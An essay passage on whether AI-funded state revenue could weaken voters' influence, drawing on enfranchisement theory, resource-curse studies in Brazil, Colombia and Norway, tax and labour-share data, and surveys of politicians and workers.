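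Lizzeri and Persico, who used an auction model to show when parties prefer cash to public goods, also proposed that elites extended the vote for their own benefit. Suppose only 100 rich people can vote, and the parties can spend 100 units on either cash or clean water worth 1.5 units to each person. As in the auction model, the parties promise water only half the time and cash otherwise, so the average voter gets 1.25 units.

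Now suppose another 100 people get the vote but pay no tax. A party needs 101 votes and can offer each of those voters only 0.99 units, which is no longer enough to beat a promise of water. Both parties therefore promise water, and the original voters get 1.5 units each. They are better off after sharing the vote, even though they still pay all the tax and nobody has threatened them. Lizzeri and Persico apply the theory to nineteenth-century Britain, where growing cities badly needed sewers and clean water.

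| Why elites shared the vote | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| To prevent revolution | Makes repression cheaper |
| To recruit and pay for mass armies | Reduces the need for soldiers |
| To get a well-educated workforce | Reduces the need for skilled workers |
| To make parties provide public goods | Little, unless the rich can buy private substitutes |

Three of these explanations support the idea that votes followed economic or military leverage. But they account better for why rulers granted the vote than for why rulers have kept it. Voters can use their votes to defend the right to vote, which the disenfranchised workers of 1832 could not do.

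### What happens when the money comes from elsewhere?

AI companies don't yet supply most of any democracy's revenue, so the closest evidence comes from elected governments that receive money their voters didn't earn, such as oil royalties or grants from a higher level of government.

*The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) studies grants from Brazil's federal government to its municipalities. The grants rise in steps with population, so a town just above a threshold gets more than a very similar town just below it. Federal auditors also check the accounts of randomly chosen municipalities for corruption.

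An extra 10 per cent in grants made auditors 4.7 percentage points more likely to find corruption and 7.3 points more likely to find a severe case. It also reduced the share of the mayor's opponents with a college degree by 2.7 points. Yet the mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points. Voters still punished mayors whom auditors had exposed, but seem to have done so less in towns with larger grants.

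In Brollo and colleagues' explanation, voters can see public services but not theft. If a mayor with a budget of 100 steals 10, services fall by 10 per cent and he looks incompetent. If he has 200 and steals 10, they fall by only 5 per cent, which voters are less likely to notice. The mayor needs as many votes as before, but he can win them by spending a smaller share of the budget on services.

Brollo and colleagues cite a study of the 1980s in which larger grants increased spending on schools and improved literacy. A town that receives a larger grant can therefore end up with both better services and a more corrupt mayor.

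This study compares large grants with small ones, so it doesn't show whether grants are worse than taxes. A mayor could hide theft just as easily in a larger budget funded by taxes. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) makes the more useful comparison in Colombia, where municipalities receive both property taxes and oil royalties. A national agency periodically revalues property, which raises tax revenue at times towns have little control over. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price.

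Between 2005 and 2011, extra property tax revenue improved school enrolment and water quality and helped towns provide health insurance for all their poor residents. The same amount in royalties had at most a tenth of the effect, and almost none in absolute terms, although the law required towns to spend royalties on these services. Royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor, find him guilty and remove him from office.

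Martínez thinks people watch the government more closely when it is spending their own taxes. He found that protests about local services became more likely after a rise in property tax and less likely after a rise in royalties, but the difference could be due to chance. Colombian mayors also can't stand for re-election, so voters couldn't directly reward a good mayor or punish a bad one. The study is therefore better evidence about whether people pay attention than about whether their votes lose force.

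It may also be a poor guide to how people would behave if they lived on payments funded by AI. People whose whole income came from the state would notice a cut within a month, while someone who gets nothing directly from an oil royalty may not notice when it goes missing.

Norway's results are more encouraging. Many Norwegian municipalities get money from nearby hydropower plants, mostly by taxing the power companies. In some, this money makes up about half of all revenue. Data centres are quite similar, in that they can also bring in a lot of tax while employing few local people. Borge, Parmer and Torvik (2015), in *Local natural resource curse?*, used rainfall and the length of steep rivers to separate the effect of hydropower money from that of local politics. They found that municipalities with more revenue provided less service for each krone they spent, but hydropower money had no worse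 an effect than other revenue.

Borge and colleagues ask why wasting a dollar of natural resource revenue should be worse than wasting a dollar of tax. That is a good question for anyone who expects AI revenue to corrupt governments. But they say their comparison of different kinds of revenue is less convincing than their result on total revenue. Norway's central government also sets most local tax rates, so residents may not think of local taxes as their own money either.

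| | Brazil | Colombia | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money studied | Federal grants | Oil royalties | Hydropower revenue |
| Compared with | Smaller grants | Property tax | Other local revenue |
| Result | More corruption, and more mayors re-elected | Almost no improvement in services, and more officials prosecuted | No worse than other revenue |

Norway as a whole is also a counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 for each citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* attributes this exception to the strong democracy and honest civil service that Norway had before it found oil. It also cites research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

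Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reviews the wider research and finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian regimes survive and increases some kinds of corruption. This is a reason to worry about corruption in a democracy that depends on AI revenue, but it doesn't show that such a democracy would become a dictatorship.

### How far does the comparison with oil go?

Writers on AI sometimes exaggerate the harm that oil wealth does to citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for a tax on AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, another autocracy with about the same resource income per head. Deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant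 deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made that comparison, attribute the difference to how much each ruler had to fear from his people. If they are right, the danger of revolt can give an autocrat a strong reason to provide for citizens whose work he doesn't need, and the next election could give elected leaders a similar reason.

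AI could still have a larger effect than oil. Oil states need people to pump the oil, run ministries and guard the palace, and AI could do more and more of this work. Oil may also run out, and AI won't run out in the same way. None of the studies in Brazil, Colombia or Norway covers people whose labour has lost its value. The residents in these studies received extra public money but could still earn a living, strike and move elsewhere for work. A higher level of government also oversaw their local governments, whereas a national government has no auditor above it.

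In some ways, AI might give governments less freedom than oil does. Many oil states own their oil, but a state that wanted money from AI would usually have to tax private companies, which can lobby, threaten to leave or finance the opposition. A government that got most of its revenue from five companies would have to keep them content. It would still need as many votes as before, but voters would have to compete with those companies for influence.

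*Position* recommends that governments introduce a "token tax", a tax on the use of AI systems, before they lose interest in helping displaced workers. The tax would also make the state less dependent on wages, which is the change the paper warns about. But without it, the state might have no money to help people who have lost their wages, so avoiding the tax seems worse. It would be safer to pay each citizen a share fixed by law than to let ministers decide every year who deserves help.

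All these forecasts also depend on how AI develops. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including Kulveit and colleagues' version, assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted. A political backlash or a financial crisis could slow that progress and let workers keep more of their leverage.

### Has the decline begun?

Nobody measures the force of a vote directly, but taxes give some idea of how much governments still need workers. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes watching where states get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About half came from personal income taxes and social security contributions, and most of the rest came from taxes on what people buy.

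Norway gets 30 per cent of its revenue from oil. For company taxes to provide the same share elsewhere, they would have to rise to more than three times their 2022 level if other taxes stayed the same, or to double that level if automation cut all other taxes by 40 per cent. Reaching 30 per cent would not prove that governments were neglecting voters, since Norway reached it without doing so.

Labour's share of income has fallen, but most of the recorded fall happened too early for current AI to have caused it. Boix cites research in which American workers' share of national income fell from about 64 per cent in the decades after the Second World War to 58 per cent from the mid-1980s onwards. Across 59 countries, labour's share fell by 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2013. Americans still earn more than half of their national income by working.

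Politicians are paying more attention to AI and jobs. Chueri and Törnberg analysed about 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. The share that discussed AI rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. Among those speeches, the share that connected AI with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. Speeches about AI and work became three times as common, but still made up about six in 1,000 speeches.

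Boix's theory predicts that politicians will respond to voters' problems, and some have. In October 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million jobs within a decade. He and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. But most politicians are more interested in speeding up AI development.

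| Response to AI and work | Share of responses mentioned in speeches |
|---|---|
| Helping people and firms to adopt AI, and investing in it | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating people who lose out | 2.3% |

The low figure for compensation could mean that parties already feel free to ignore displaced workers. A simpler explanation is that few voters have yet lost enough to demand it, and Chueri and Törnberg describe AI's effects on jobs as unsettled. Politicians mention training nine times as often as compensation, which suggests that most still expect the economy to need workers. If millions of people lost their jobs and compensation stayed at about 2 per cent, that would be good evidence against Boix. (Speeches also measure what politicians talk about, and governments can spend a lot of money on things they rarely discuss.)

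Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". This doesn't show that AI caused their pessimism, because pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politicians.

If fear of AI does make people lose faith in politics, that could either reduce or increase their influence. People who think the system is rigged may stop voting, which makes them easier for politicians to ignore. Or they may vote for whoever promises to overturn it, which gives other parties an urgent reason to win them back. Money alone might not win them back, since one in five workers in Jacobs's survey said they would keep their job even if they could have 120 per cent of their salary without working.

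Voters can still punish a government, as they did when Republicans lost heavily in the 2026 House elections. But those losses are little evidence of how governments treat people whose votes they don't need, and the economic argument predicts that neglect would begin with those people.

Towns that host large data centres might provide the first useful evidence. Researchers could compare towns that came to rely on data-centre taxes with similar towns that competed for the same projects and lost. They could see whether the first group spent less on schools in areas that voted against the council, and whether its councils became harder to remove.
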